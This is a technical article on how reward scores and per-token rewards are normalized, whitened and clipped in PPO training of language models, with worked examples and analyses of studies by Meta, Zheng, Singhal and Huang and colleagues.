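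The controller corrects for a wrong scale because the optimal policy depends only on the ratio R/β. If every score is 1.66 times larger, a β 1.66 times larger gives the same optimal policy, still 6 nats from the original model. At 2% per batch, β needs about 25 of the run's roughly 1,950 batches to make up the difference. A tenfold error takes about 114 batches. With a fixed β, the error would last the whole run, and the policy would settle at a different distance from the original model.

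Some effects of the scale remain. The divergence starts at zero, so β initially falls by 2% per batch regardless of the scores, and a policy with oversized scores can overshoot the target before β recovers. The critic also has to predict larger values, and the fixed score of −1 for a continuation without a period in the right place becomes a milder penalty. A more basic limitation is that the controller has the same target divergence however accurate the reward model is. If the scores were mostly noise, β would still keep falling until the divergence reached 6 nats.

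Normalization therefore mattered less for the style tasks, where the controller was running, than for summarization, where the team fixed β at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit posts. Those two values differ about threefold, so giving scores unit variance doesn't produce one β that suits every task.

PyTorch still documents the 2019 controller as a component for reinforcement learning, but Lambert reports that the developers of TRL, a widely used training library, deleted their version when they rewrote the library. Practitioners have returned to a small fixed β, so the scale of the scores matters again. Many recipes for reasoning models, which often get their rewards from automatic checks instead of a reward model, have no KL penalty. In a 2026 recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert's team found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered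 the reward, so they chose β = 0. Without a penalty, dividing the scores by a constant changes the size of the numbers the optimizer and critic handle, but not which policy is best.

### Llama 2's whitened scores

Meta rescaled the reward scores and kept the KL coefficient β fixed when it trained the chat models in *Llama 2* (2023). It had separate reward models for safety and helpfulness. PPO used the safety score if the prompt was tagged as potentially leading to unsafe responses, or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. Each score was a probability produced by a sigmoid. Meta reversed the sigmoid with the logit function, log(p/(1 − p)), then whitened the result and subtracted the KL penalty.

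The logit recovers the reward model's original linear output, undoing the sigmoid's compression of high and low scores. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. Whitening the probabilities directly would have given the policy little extra reward for improving on responses that already scored well.

Meta says it whitens the scores to make training more stable and to balance them properly with the KL penalty. After whitening, β is the penalty per nat of divergence, measured in standard deviations of score, whichever reward model supplies the scores. Meta set β to 0.01 for its 7- and 13-billion-parameter models and 0.005 for the 34- and 70-billion-parameter ones. A gain of one standard deviation in score could therefore offset the penalty on 100 nats of divergence for the smaller models and 200 for the larger ones, compared with 33 in OpenAI's 2019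 work on Reddit posts. Part of the difference is probably due to length, because divergence adds up over tokens and a chat response can have many more of them than a short summary.

The only support for the claim that whitening the scores improves stability is Meta's own statement. Its account of PPO includes no comparison with unwhitened scores, and doesn't specify whether the mean and standard deviation came from a fixed sample, the current batch, or statistics updated during training.

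Whitening a mixture of scores from two reward models also balances them only on average. Suppose half the scores are helpfulness scores with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and half are safety scores with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. The mixture has a standard deviation of 2.18, so whitening leaves the helpfulness scores with a standard deviation of 0.46 and the safety scores with 0.92. The KL penalty is therefore twice as heavy on helpfulness prompts, relative to the spread of their scores. Normalizing each reward model's scores separately before combining them would remove that difference.

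### A test with fixed constants in 2025

Yin and colleagues compared ways of normalizing rewards when the reward model scores each segment of a response, usually a short phrase, instead of the whole. They trained Phi3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, against the sum of the segment scores. One run used unnormalized scores. A second normalized every segment with the mean and standard deviation of all segment scores in the calibration data, and a third calculated them from the scores of final segments only. Their own method fits the mean and standard deviation as linear functions of log(p), where p is the segment's position as a fraction of the response.

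| Constants used | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 29.9% | 7.25 |
| All segments | 17.3% | 31.3% | 7.14 |
| Final segments | 20.3% | 29.2% | 7.10 |
| Dependent on position | 31.1% | 34.0% | 7.65 |

A single pair of constants did not consistently improve results. The differences among the first three rows on AlpacaEval, which has 805 prompts, are small enough to be noise. Constants that depended on position improved results on all three tests, including by 11 points on AlpacaEval.

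The result doesn't apply directly when each response gets a single score, because subtracting a constant then leaves the best policy unchanged. Subtracting a constant from every segment's score changes a response's total in proportion to its number of segments. If the mean is −1, normalizing adds a point for each segment, which rewards the policy for writing more of them. Part of the gain from position-dependent constants may come from correcting such incentives. The policy trained with them wrote the shortest AlpacaEval responses of the four, averaging 2,257 characters, while the others averaged 2,420 to 2,551.

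Yin and colleagues kept β at 0.01, the default in the OpenRLHF library they used. This also complicates their main comparison, in which segment scores reached 31.1% on AlpacaEval and ordinary whole-response scores reached 27.1%. If a response has 25 segments whose normalized scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 5. With the same β, the KL penalty is then one-fifth as large relative to the reward as it is with one normalized score. Some of the segment method's advantage could come from this weaker penalty, which lets the model drift further from its starting point. Repeating the comparison at equal KL divergence, or tuning β separately for each method, would show how much.

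## Normalizing scores with running statistics during training

Developers compute fixed constants from responses scored before PPO begins, but the policy soon generates different responses, whose scores may have a different mean and spread. With running statistics, the training code updates a mean μ and a standard deviation σ with each batch, then uses them to normalize the scores. Developers therefore don't need to score a calibration sample first. Yin and colleagues describe fixed calibration constants as the usual choice in open-source PPO code, but two 2023 studies that tested score normalization on 7-billion-parameter models both used running statistics.

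### Merging each batch into the running statistics

Suppose the code has already seen n scores with mean μ and variance v, and a new batch has m scores with mean μ_b and variance v_b. With d = μ_b − μ, the update is

μ_new = μ + d·m / (n + m)

v_new = [ n·v + m·v_b + d²·n·m / (n + m) ] / (n + m),

and σ is the square root of v_new. The last term in the brackets accounts for the distance between the two means, which spreads the combined scores out. For example, ten batches of 128 scores might have a mean of 2.0 and a variance of 4.0. If an eleventh batch has a mean of 3.1 and a variance of 1.0, the running mean moves to 2.1 and the variance to 3.83, so σ falls from 2.00 to 1.96.

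The same formula appears in OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.utils*, part of a library for training language models with reinforcement learning, and in the Farama Foundation's Gymnasium, a toolkit for simulated games and robots. In its design for specialized hardware, *HEPPO-GAE* (2025) standardizes PPO rewards with Welford's algorithm, which is the same calculation applied to one score at a time.

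OpenDILab's code starts with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a count of 10⁻²⁴, which is so small that the first batch replaces the starting values. The code multiplies the variance by n/(n − 1) before taking the square root, which raises the standard deviation by only 0.4% for 128 scores. The update function's output is easier to misuse, because it contains the mean and standard deviation of the current batch, while the running values are stored separately. A trainer that normalizes with this output is whitening each batch instead of using the running statistics.

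Large runs split each batch across many GPUs, and every GPU needs the same μ and σ so that identical responses get the same reward on every machine. XuanCe, a reinforcement learning library, computes the exact standard deviation in two rounds of communication. The processes first pool their scores to get a common mean, then pool their squared deviations from it. Averaging the GPUs' standard deviations can give a very different result. If one GPU has scores of 0 and 2 and another has scores of 4 and 6, each has a standard deviation of 1, but the four scores together have a standard deviation of 2.24. When prompts go to GPUs at random, averaging the variances causes a smaller error, understating the variance by about 6% with 16 responses on each GPU.

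### How far back the statistics reach

The merging formula produces a cumulative average, which gives old and new scores the same weight, so the hundredth batch counts for only 1%. A moving window keeps only the last N batches, and an exponential average shrinks the weight of older batches by a constant factor at each update. Tianshou, another reinforcement learning library, provides both a moving average and a cumulative one. PyTorch recommends the cumulative version of its normalizer for critic targets that are roughly stationary, because it gives a slightly tighter estimate than an exponential average in that case. RLHF scores aren't stationary when training works, because PPO is meant to raise them.

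Averaging the statistics over more batches reduces sampling noise. With 64 responses per batch, the batch mean is typically off by about 12.5% of the true standard deviation σ, and the batch standard deviation by about 9%. Averaging over ten batches reduces these errors to 4% and 3%. A single batch of 1,024 responses has slightly smaller errors without using earlier batches. *REINFORCE++* (2025), which normalizes advantages over the whole batch, similarly argues that the mean and standard deviation converge to stable constants with 1,024 or more responses. However, a large batch removes only the sampling noise, and the true mean still moves as the policy improves.

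### What moves during training

Suppose the scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 early in training. A response with a raw score of 8 then gets a normalized reward of (8 − 2)/2 = +3. Once the policy's average score reaches 8, the same response gets a normalized reward of 0. The normalized reward measures how a response compares with the policy's other recent responses.

Subtracting the running mean doesn't change which responses PPO favors, but it does change what the critic has to learn. Without centering, the critic's average target rises with the policy's scores. Centering keeps that average near zero, but the target for any particular response falls as the policy improves, so the critic has to revise what it learned earlier. Centering helps the critic most when scores on all prompts rise by the same amount, because the targets then hardly move. With a short window, the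 average normalized score stays close to zero however much the policy improves, so developers also need to log the raw scores to track progress.

A change in σ alters the effective strength of the KL penalty. Dividing scores by σ is equivalent to multiplying β by σ, so a run with β = 0.05 and σ = 2 has an effective coefficient of 0.10 in the reward model's own units. If σ falls to 1, the effective coefficient falls to 0.05, and the policy can drift twice as far for the same gain in raw score, even though β is unchanged. According to Lambert, most modern implementations keep β static, so they don't correct for this. The adaptive controller in the training library verl would correct for it.

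The kind of average can decide whether the effective coefficient drifts at all. Consider a run of 200 batches in which the average score climbs steadily from 0 to 4, while the standard deviation within each batch stays at 1. With β = 0.05, the last batch would look like this:

| Statistics | μ | σ | Average normalized score | Effective KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, from the starting policy | 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.050 |
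| Cumulative | 2.0 | 1.53 | 1.3 | 0.076 |
| Last ten batches | 3.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.050 |

The cumulative σ grows because it includes the rise in the mean. This makes the KL penalty 53% heavier, even though the responses in each batch are no more varied than before.

Reports from training runs suggest that σ changes little while training is going well. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found in *A Long Way to Go* that it stayed "relatively constant". In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the distribution of scores kept its shape during stable training and developed a long tail once the policy collapsed into a fixed pattern. A long tail raises σ. If 5% of a batch follows a pattern that scores 8 points above the rest, σ rises from 1 to about 2, which doubles the effective KL coefficient. Normalization then slightly restrains reward hacking, but it also halves the reward differences among the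 other 95% of responses.

### Dividing, centering and clipping

Some implementations divide by σ without subtracting μ, which Zheng and colleagues call reward scaling. The version they tested divides each reward by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of rewards. This method comes from games and robotics, where rewards can arrive at every step and their accumulated value sets the scale of the critic's targets. In those tasks, it makes sense not to subtract the mean, because subtracting a constant at every step changes how much an agent gains by prolonging the episode. Subtracting the mean doesn't have this effect when each response gets a single score.

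Running normalization keeps the score of −1 for responses without an EOS token one standard deviation below the current mean, provided the code assigns that score after normalizing. A critic copied from the reward model starts out predicting raw scores instead of normalized ones, but pretraining it on normalized rewards before PPO starts would remove the mismatch.

After centering and dividing, many implementations clip the result:

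reward = clip( (r − μ)/σ , −δ, δ ).

If scores follow a normal distribution, a limit of δ = 10, the default in Tianshou's normalizer, changes almost no scores. At δ = 0.5, the value in an example from Hugging Face's *Training customization*, 62% of scores are set to one of the two limits. At δ = 0.3, a setting that Zheng and colleagues tested, 76% are, so for most responses the reward indicates only whether the score was above or below average.

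Clipping removes the extra reward for extreme scores. A response five standard deviations above the mean gets the same reward as one 0.3 standard deviations above it, so the policy gains nothing by pushing an exploit further. But the exploit's reward is still above average, so PPO keeps making it more likely.

Strict clipping also makes the KL penalty larger relative to the scores. At δ = 0.3, the standard deviation of the normalized scores falls from 1 to 0.28. If the code subtracts the penalty after clipping, the two together limit how far the optimal policy can drift from the starting policy, though clipping alone sets no limit. The optimal policy's average clipped score can be at most 2δ higher than the starting policy's, and this gain must be at least as large as the penalty, which is β times the divergence. The divergence therefore can't exceed 2δ/β, which is 12 nats for δ = 0.3 and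 β = 0.05.

A tight limit works badly when the statistics lag behind the policy. In the 200-batch example, a cumulative average with δ = 0.3 would give 94% of the last batch the maximum reward, so PPO would have little information about which responses were better. With statistics from the last ten batches, 42% would reach the upper limit and 35% the lower one.

### Zheng and colleagues' comparison

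Zheng and colleagues tested these operations on a Chinese chat model with 7 billion parameters. They used 20,000 prompts for helpfulness and 8,000 for harmlessness, sampled 128 responses at a time, and updated the policy and critic on 32 at a time. Most comparisons used a random subset of the data, and the team stopped runs once it had enough results to compare the methods. Because scores had not measured quality reliably, the team tracked KL divergence from the supervised model, response length and perplexity, which measures how uncertain the policy is about its own text. Collapsed policies wrote longer responses and had lower perplexity on them.

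Reward scaling made no visible difference to training, although a figure caption in the paper by Zheng and colleagues lists it among the operations that improve stability. They contrast this result with earlier findings by Engstrom and colleagues, who studied PPO outside language modeling. The lack of effect is roughly what we would expect from the formulas. The runs seem to have had no KL penalty, since Zheng and colleagues contrast them with later runs that had one. Without a penalty, dividing the scores mainly changes the size of the updates, and an optimizer such as AdamW cancels most of that change.

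Normalizing and clipping the scores steadied training, but only for a time. With the clipping limit δ set to 0.3, the run looked stable, but its metrics kept climbing, and Zheng and colleagues concluded that it would also collapse if it continued. Looser limits let the policy change more and reach higher scores in the second half of training. Because higher scores didn't imply better responses, they had no reliable way to choose δ. They recommend a loose limit together with other constraints on the policy.

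Normalizing and clipping the advantages had similar effects, but the clipping limit was harder to tune, so Zheng and colleagues prefer to adjust the rewards. Combining operations caused new problems, as changes to the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss. Two combinations converged: reward scaling with critic clipping, and normalizing and clipping both the rewards and the advantages without critic clipping. They advise against combining these methods any further.

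The KL penalty mattered more. With β = 0.05, training remained stable for longer, and the drift corrected itself late in the run. Of the constraints the team compared, only the KL penalty and an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for varied choices, gave lasting stability. However, runs with the entropy bonus failed when the team changed the bonus's clipping threshold by 10%. Each increase in β lowered both the scores and the drift. All settings fluctuated early in training.

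Anthropic had earlier reported no significant effect from the KL penalty, but its coefficient was 0.001, fifty times smaller. This comparison is approximate without the spread of each reward model's scores. The difference between clipping and the KL penalty makes sense because a clipped score gives the policy the same push toward an exploit however far it has drifted, while the penalty grows with the drift until it cancels the push.

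Zheng and colleagues combined the methods they judged most effective into a recipe called PPO-max:

1. Normalize and clip the scores using a historical mean and variance.
2. Subtract the KL penalty from the result, so that the clip never reduces the penalty.
3. Start the critic as a copy of the reward model and pretrain it before PPO.
4. Clip the critic's loss and the overall gradient.
5. Keep only a small buffer of past responses, so that the policy learns from recent ones.
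6. Add a language-modeling loss on pretraining data, to limit the loss of general ability.

PPO-max stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human annotators preferred the English model trained with it to the supervised model by 62% to 5% on harmlessness prompts and by 44% to 30% on helpfulness prompts. These results show that the whole recipe works, but not how much normalization contributes, because there is no run of PPO-max without the first step. PPO-max also pairs reward clipping with critic clipping, which isn't one of the two combinations that converged in the earlier test. The KL penalty may make this pairing safe. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they aimed for stability more than final performance, and that stability doesn't guarantee a better model.

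### Shorter responses in Singhal and colleagues' runs

Singhal and colleagues tested running normalization as a way to stop PPO from making responses longer. They subtracted the mean reward and divided by the standard deviation, using values of both averaged over previous batches, and didn't clip the result. They call this reward scaling and cite Zheng and colleagues for it, but the operation that had no effect in Zheng and colleagues' runs did not subtract the mean.

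The policies were 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models. Standard PPO used β = 0.04, batches of 64 responses and 150 to 200 steps. The reward models were trained on three datasets: WebGPT, with about 20,000 human comparisons of answers to general questions; Stack, with 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes; and RLCD, with 40,000 synthetic pairs of chat responses. For each dataset, 12 simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared responses to 500 prompts with those of standard PPO. Singhal and colleagues also trained policies with β = 0.12 and no normalization.

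| Dataset | Policy | Length in tokens | Average raw score | Preferred to standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Supervised model | 100 | −0.45 | 42% |
| WebGPT | Standard PPO | 230 | 0.25 | – |
| WebGPT | Running normalization | 128 | −0.05 | 49% |
| WebGPT | β = 0.12 | 120 | −0.06 | 45% |
| Stack | Supervised model | 203 | 0.05 | 42% |
| Stack | Standard PPO | 257 | 0.74 | – |
| Stack | Running normalization | 249 | 0.40 | 46% |
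| Stack | β = 0.12 | 250 | 0.30 | 45% |
| RLCD | Supervised model | 59 | 4.4 | 37% |
| RLCD | Standard PPO | 94 | 5.5 | – |
| RLCD | Running normalization | 82 | 5.0 | 41% |
| RLCD | β = 0.12 | 97 | 5.2 | 43% |

Normalization gave shorter responses and lower scores on all three datasets, keeping 51% to 57% of standard PPO's gain in score. On WebGPT, this was a good trade, since the responses were just over half as long and the annotators liked them almost as much. On Stack and RLCD, the annotators preferred standard PPO by statistically significant margins, and on Stack the responses were hardly any shorter.

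On WebGPT and Stack, normalization looks much like tripling β, so it may have just made the KL penalty heavier, though this explanation seems doubtful for WebGPT. In raw units, the coefficient of the normalized runs was 0.04σ, which equals 0.12 if σ = 3. Singhal and colleagues don't report σ, but 3 seems too large for WebGPT, where the reward model agreed with the labels on only 62% of pairs. If its scores were well-calibrated log odds, the typical gap between two responses would be around 0.5, and σ among responses to the same prompt would be well below 1. Overconfidence and differences between prompts could raise σ, though probably not to 3. If σ was below 1, normalization made the penalty lighter than in standard PPO, and the policy should have reached a higher score, but it reached a lower one.

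The RLCD results also fit this explanation poorly. Tripling β didn't shorten the responses, while normalization cut them by 12 tokens. Normalization also ended with a lower score than the β = 0.12 run, so on this explanation its effective coefficient would have to be above 0.12, and Singhal and colleagues found that larger values interfered with convergence.

Normalization also changed the critic's targets, which is another possible explanation. On RLCD, the supervised model's responses averaged 4.4, so the critic in standard PPO had to predict large positive values, while the normalized run centered them near zero. If that offset had been holding standard PPO back, normalization should have helped most on RLCD, but it did worst there. The comparison includes only length, score and preference, and not the final KL divergence of each run, which would show whether the normalized policies had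 stayed closer to the supervised model. It also has a single figure for each setting. With 500 prompts, the preference rates have a standard error of about 2 points, which is too large to separate normalization from a higher β on Stack or RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues found that the KL coefficient and the batch size were the most important settings for getting PPO to converge. Zheng and colleagues had a similar experience with stability.

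### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Fu and colleagues compared running normalization with bounded rewards, but most other newer tests come from algorithms that train without a critic. These algorithms sample a group of responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the group's average. Most of these tests concern advantages, so they are relevant to running normalization only through the step the two methods share, dividing by σ.

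*DCPO* (2025) comes closest to running statistics. It keeps a cumulative mean and variance for each prompt, using the same merging formula, and blends them with the current step's statistics, which fluctuate more. Suppose a policy gets four of eight answers to a math problem right on the first pass and all eight right on the second. The second group alone has a standard deviation of zero, so comparing its answers gives no learning signal. The cumulative mean is 0.75 and the cumulative standard deviation is 0.43, so with these statistics each correct answer in the second group still gets a normalized score of +0.58.

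Dividing by a very small σ can also destabilize training. *Part I* (2025), a study of common reinforcement learning techniques for reasoning models, found this on easy problems, where most rewards in a batch were the same. The small σ inflated the advantages and produced oversized gradients, and training improved without the division. Running statistics would delay this problem because earlier, more varied batches keep σ larger. Reward model scores are also less likely to be identical than marks for right and wrong answers.

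*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) raises a related objection to dividing graded rewards by each group's own standard deviation. Rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 reflect much larger differences in quality than rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, but the division removes this distinction. In a diagnostic run, subtracting the mean without dividing led to faster improvement and a higher peak reward. Running statistics avoid this problem because all prompts share one σ, so the first group's differences remain ten times as large as the second's.

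Other training runs suggest that the choice matters little. For its reasoning model *Magistral* (2025), Mistral tried normalizing advantages within each minibatch, within each group, and not at all. It found no significant difference in test performance or in how quickly responses grew longer. Singhal and colleagues' normalized runs, by contrast, had produced clearly shorter responses on WebGPT. Dividing by σ changes the effective β only when there is a KL penalty, which some reasoning recipes omit.

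## Whitening the per-token rewards in each batch

Score normalization changes one number per response. OpenAI's 2019 code also rescales the per-token rewards after subtracting the KL penalty and before computing advantages. It whitens the rewards of all tokens in all responses together.

### The whitening function

In their blog post on the 2019 code, Huang and colleagues print the function that does this. It takes a set of numbers r with mean m and variance v, and computes

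(r − m) / √(v + 10⁻⁸),

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. A switch named shift_mean determines what happens next. If it is on, which is the default, the function returns these values, which have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If it is off, the function adds m back to each of them. OpenAI's code whitens advantages with the switch on and rewards with it off. The name invites mistakes, and the blog post's own description has the switch backwards: it says that turning it on restores the mean, but the printed code restores the mean when the switch is off.

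Writing σ for the standard deviation of the rewards, a whitened reward is therefore

r′ = (r − m)/σ + m = r/σ + m(1 − 1/σ).

The function divides every reward by σ and then adds the same constant to each. The table shows the result for the four-token response from the earlier example, treated as the whole batch. Its rewards have a mean of 0.4925 and a standard deviation of 0.868.

| Token | Reward | Whitened, mean added back | Whitened, mean removed |
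|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.087 | −0.579 |
| 2 | 0.005 | −0.069 | −0.562 |
| 3 | −0.02 | −0.098 | −0.591 |
| 4 | 1.995 | 2.224 | 1.732 |
| Total | 1.97 | 1.97 | 0 |

Adding the mean back keeps the batch's total reward at 1.97, but the reward for each of the first three tokens falls by roughly 0.08 and the reward for the last token rises by 0.23.

Unlike score normalization, whitening doesn't change the relative weight of the KL penalty. It also uses a different σ, which mainly reflects the one large entry in each response because most per-token rewards are close to zero. If the KL penalty is small and responses have T tokens, σ is approximately the root-mean-square score divided by √T. It therefore depends on the length of the responses and how far the average score is from zero, as well as on how much the scores vary. If every response in a batch has 50 tokens and a score of 4.5,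 σ is 0.63 even though the scores don't vary.

Whitening makes the reward model's arbitrary zero point matter again. A constant added to every score, such as the bias that gives the reference demonstrations a mean score of zero, normally cancels out once the critic has learned it. With whitening, the constant changes the batch mean m and standard deviation σ, which changes every token's reward.

### Minibatches, padding and the variance formula

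The 2019 code reshuffles each batch into minibatches on every pass and whitens within each minibatch, so a response's rewards change slightly between passes, depending on which other responses are in its minibatch. If 50-token responses had scores with a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.9, σ would typically be off by about 5% in a minibatch of 64 responses and by less than 2% in one of 512. Huang and colleagues use a single minibatch of 512 in their summarization runs, so they need to whiten only once per batch.

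Padding can make a larger difference. Responses vary in length, so the code pads them to fit a rectangular array. If a 30-token response scores 4.5 and is padded to 53 positions, σ is 0.81 over the response's own tokens and 0.61 over all 53 positions. Including the padding therefore makes the whitened score 32% larger.

Version 0.8.3 of the TRL library computes the mean m and variance σ² under a mask that leaves out the padding. But the whitening function still rewrites every position in the array, so a padding reward of 0 becomes m(1 − 1/σ). Unless later code sets those positions back to zero, they count toward the response's return. OpenAI's 2019 system didn't have this problem because it sampled a fixed number of tokens, continuing past any EOS token, so every response had the same number of rewards.

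The variance formula matters less. TensorFlow, which OpenAI used in 2019, divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of values n, while PyTorch divides by n − 1 by default. In an example from Huang and colleagues with nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, dividing by n gives a variance of 0.0667 and a smallest whitened reward of 0.051, while dividing by n − 1 gives 0.0750 and 0.139. This difference can confuse someone checking a reproduction on a toy example, but with 15,000 tokens in a batch, it changes σ by about 0.003%.

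### The argument that whitening is redundant

In *The embarrassing redundancy of reward whitening and reward normalization in PPO*, a blog post, Jiacheng Liu argues that PPO can get the effect of either operation through settings it already has. For whitening, the argument runs as follows:

1. Whitening replaces each reward r with w·r + b, where w = 1/σ and b = m(1 − 1/σ).
2. Adding up rewards to the end of the response turns the return G into w·G + b′, where b′ is the sum of the constants still to come.
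3. If the critic's prediction changes from V to w·V + b′, the advantage changes from A to w·A.
4. PPO usually whitens the advantages too, which cancels w in the policy update. In the critic's loss, a different loss coefficient can cancel it.

Score normalization also requires a matching change in β. The same steps then apply, and the constant b appears only at the last token.

Jiacheng Liu also answers some objections. With λ below 1, the advantage is still a linear function of rewards and predictions, so w still factors out. The values of w and b differ from batch to batch, but in a large batch they are close to their long-run values. The remaining objection is that, with γ = 1, b′ equals b times the number of tokens left in the response, which the critic doesn't know in advance. Liu thinks a critic can learn to adjust for position and predict roughly how many tokens will follow.

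That answer works for score normalization, where every response receives the constant exactly once. It also works for whitening when all responses have the same length, as in OpenAI's 2019 code. It fails for whitening when the policy can choose when to stop. The critic can subtract only the number of tokens it expects, so at λ = 1 the advantage becomes

w·A + b·(tokens actually remaining − tokens expected).

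A response that runs ten tokens longer than expected has an extra 10b in its early advantages, and one that stops ten tokens early has 10b less. Whitening the advantages can't remove this offset, because it differs between responses. However accurately the critic predicts length, the policy still gains by making responses longer or shorter, depending on the sign of b.

The critic has to learn even the part that it can absorb. If every response has 50 tokens and scores 4.5, the critic's target is 4.5 at every position without whitening, but with whitening it rises from 4.5 at the first token to 7.09 at the last. A critic copied from the reward model has to learn that slope and keep adjusting it as m and σ change during training.

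### An incentive to write shorter or longer responses

With γ = 1, the total whitened reward of a T-token response is its original total divided by σ, plus T·m(1 − 1/σ). The second term depends on the response only through its length.

Suppose again that the responses in a batch have 50 tokens and score 4.5, with no KL penalty. The mean reward m is 4.5/50 = 0.09 and σ is 0.63, so whitening adds 0.09 × (1 − 1/0.63), or about −0.053, to every token. Ten extra tokens lower the total by 0.53 in whitened units, which is 0.33 points on the reward model's scale after multiplying by σ. In the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.33 corresponds to a 58% chance of being preferred, so a summary ten tokens longer than another would have to win 58% of comparisons against it to receive the same total reward.

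This calculation follows from the definition of the whitening function, not from an experiment. In the reward model's units, whitening is equivalent to subtracting m(1 − σ) for every token, which acts as an unintended length penalty. The penalty per token also changes during training, as the next table shows. Each row assumes that all responses in the batch have the same score and length and that there is no KL penalty.

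| Score | Tokens | m | σ | Constant added to each token | Effect of 20% more tokens, in score points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3.5 | 50 | −0.07 | 0.49 | +0.073 | +0.36 |
| 4.5 | 50 | 0.09 | 0.63 | −0.053 | −0.33 |
| 9 | 50 | 0.18 | 1.26 | +0.037 | +0.47 |
| 4.5 | 500 | 0.009 | 0.20 | −0.036 | −0.72 |

When m is negative, the length penalty becomes a bonus. A weak starting policy, whose responses might average −3.5, therefore gets more reward for writing longer ones. Once its average score rises above zero, the bonus becomes a penalty. These effects reverse when σ exceeds 1, which happens when the root-mean-square score is above roughly √T, which is about 7 points for 50 tokens and 22 for 500. Long chat responses would therefore normally be penalized if their average score is positive, and the penalty can be substantial. In the last row, a response that is 20% longer has to score 0.72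 higher to offset it.

Removing the mean without adding it back, as in advantage whitening, would be worse. In the 50-token example with a score of 4.5, the penalty for ten extra tokens would then be 0.9 points instead of 0.33. Dividing the rewards by σ without subtracting the mean would avoid the problem, because no constant would accumulate across tokens.

The same effect is also known in reinforcement learning outside language models. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, includes two in which an agent can either keep moving between two states until time runs out or end the episode early. The reward for every step is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm that wrongly learns negative rewards everywhere will always end the episode early, so it does well on the second task and badly on the first.

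Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove a related result in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. If people's preferences depend on the sum of rewards over each segment of behavior, and episodes can vary in length, even unlimited comparisons may not identify a reward function with the right optimal policies. One reason is that a constant added to every step cancels when people compare two segments of equal length, but can still change which policy is best. Reward models for language avoid this problem because they score whole responses, but whitening then introduces it.

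### Huang and colleagues' comparison

Huang and colleagues tested PPO with and without reward whitening on summarizing Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. They used three sizes of Pythia, a family of openly available language models, with four random seeds for each size. To make the work easier to reproduce, they used one learning rate, 3 × 10⁻⁶, for all stages and model sizes, and they kept the failed runs in their results.

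PPO went through the training prompts about 8.6 times and made four passes over each batch, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.95. GPT-3.5 then compared each policy's summaries with the human-written ones for posts in the validation set. The team prompted it to choose the summary that better covered the important points without unimportant details, and randomized the order of the two summaries. GPT-3.5 preferred the summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy trained without whitening nearly 80% of the time.

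With whitening, the policies wrote shorter summaries and had a lower win rate. When Huang and colleagues compared summaries of similar length, measured relative to the human summary of the same post, the policies did about equally well with and without whitening. They show these results in plots and don't state the size of either difference. Their main plot by length uses one seed of the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and separate plots show the other seeds and sizes, including some policies that had learned to exploit the reward model.

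The lower win rate is weak evidence about quality apart from length, because PPO's win rate in these experiments rose as its summaries got longer. Either GPT-3.5 was biased toward length or the longer summaries were better. The summaries that human labelers preferred were also slightly longer, with a median of 32 tokens compared with 30 for the rejected ones.

Length can account for much more than that. Singhal and colleagues sorted responses into groups 20 tokens wide and compared PPO's scores with the supervised model's within each group. On the WebGPT questions, only 2% of PPO's overall gain in score remained after this grouping. In such a setting, any operation that shortens responses will lower the average score, even if responses of a given length are just as good as before.

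The results fit the length term. If the average score was positive and σ was below 1, whitening penalized the policy for each token, which should give shorter summaries of about the same quality at each length. The reward model gave one of the team's PPO completions a score of 4.50, which meets both conditions for most summaries.

But the fit doesn't prove that the length term was the cause. The summaries can have at most 53 tokens, and for a 30-token summary σ reaches 1 at a score of only 5.6. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for TRL's version of this pipeline, shows two sample summaries that score 3.92 and 6.84. With scores that high and summaries that short, the length penalty could be close to zero or even a bonus.

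The treatment of padding also matters. The function that Huang and colleagues print has no mask. If their training code whitened all 53 positions and counted the padding rewards in the return, every response would receive the same constant 53 times, which would give the model no incentive to stop early.

Slower learning could also have made the summaries shorter. Whitening gives the critic larger targets near the end of each response, but its predictions can still usefully move only 0.2 per batch. A policy that learned less would stay closer to the supervised model, which writes shorter summaries than PPO does. The comparison at equal length is some evidence against this explanation. PPO beat the supervised model at every length, so a policy that had learned less should have done somewhat worse than the unwhitened one at each length. However, the results are available only as plots, so a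 small gap would be easy to miss.

Another run that divides the rewards by σ without adding the constant could distinguish between these explanations. The summaries should return to their unwhitened length if the length term is responsible, but stay short if the larger targets are.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the comparison, but other work shows that PPO can learn without reward whitening. Liu and colleagues reproduced an earlier system that steers the sentiment of text written by GPT-2 large, and turned off both reward whitening and the adaptive KL controller. They chose the number of PPO steps to match the earlier system's performance, so we can't tell from this result whether whitening speeds up learning. The share of continuations with positive sentiment rose from 23% before PPO to 52% after 100 steps. It reached 86% after 900 steps, so training did not collapse, although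 the text became somewhat less fluent. The continuations had at most 20 tokens, so any length effect would be small. Liu and colleagues left both settings on for their 7-billion-parameter chatbot.

Hugging Face ran TRL's implementation on the 1-billion-parameter supervised and reward models from the summarization study, with reward whitening off, which is the default. GPT-4o mini preferred the resulting policy's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the supervised model's. Hugging Face gives no result for the same run with whitening on.

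## Whitening the advantages

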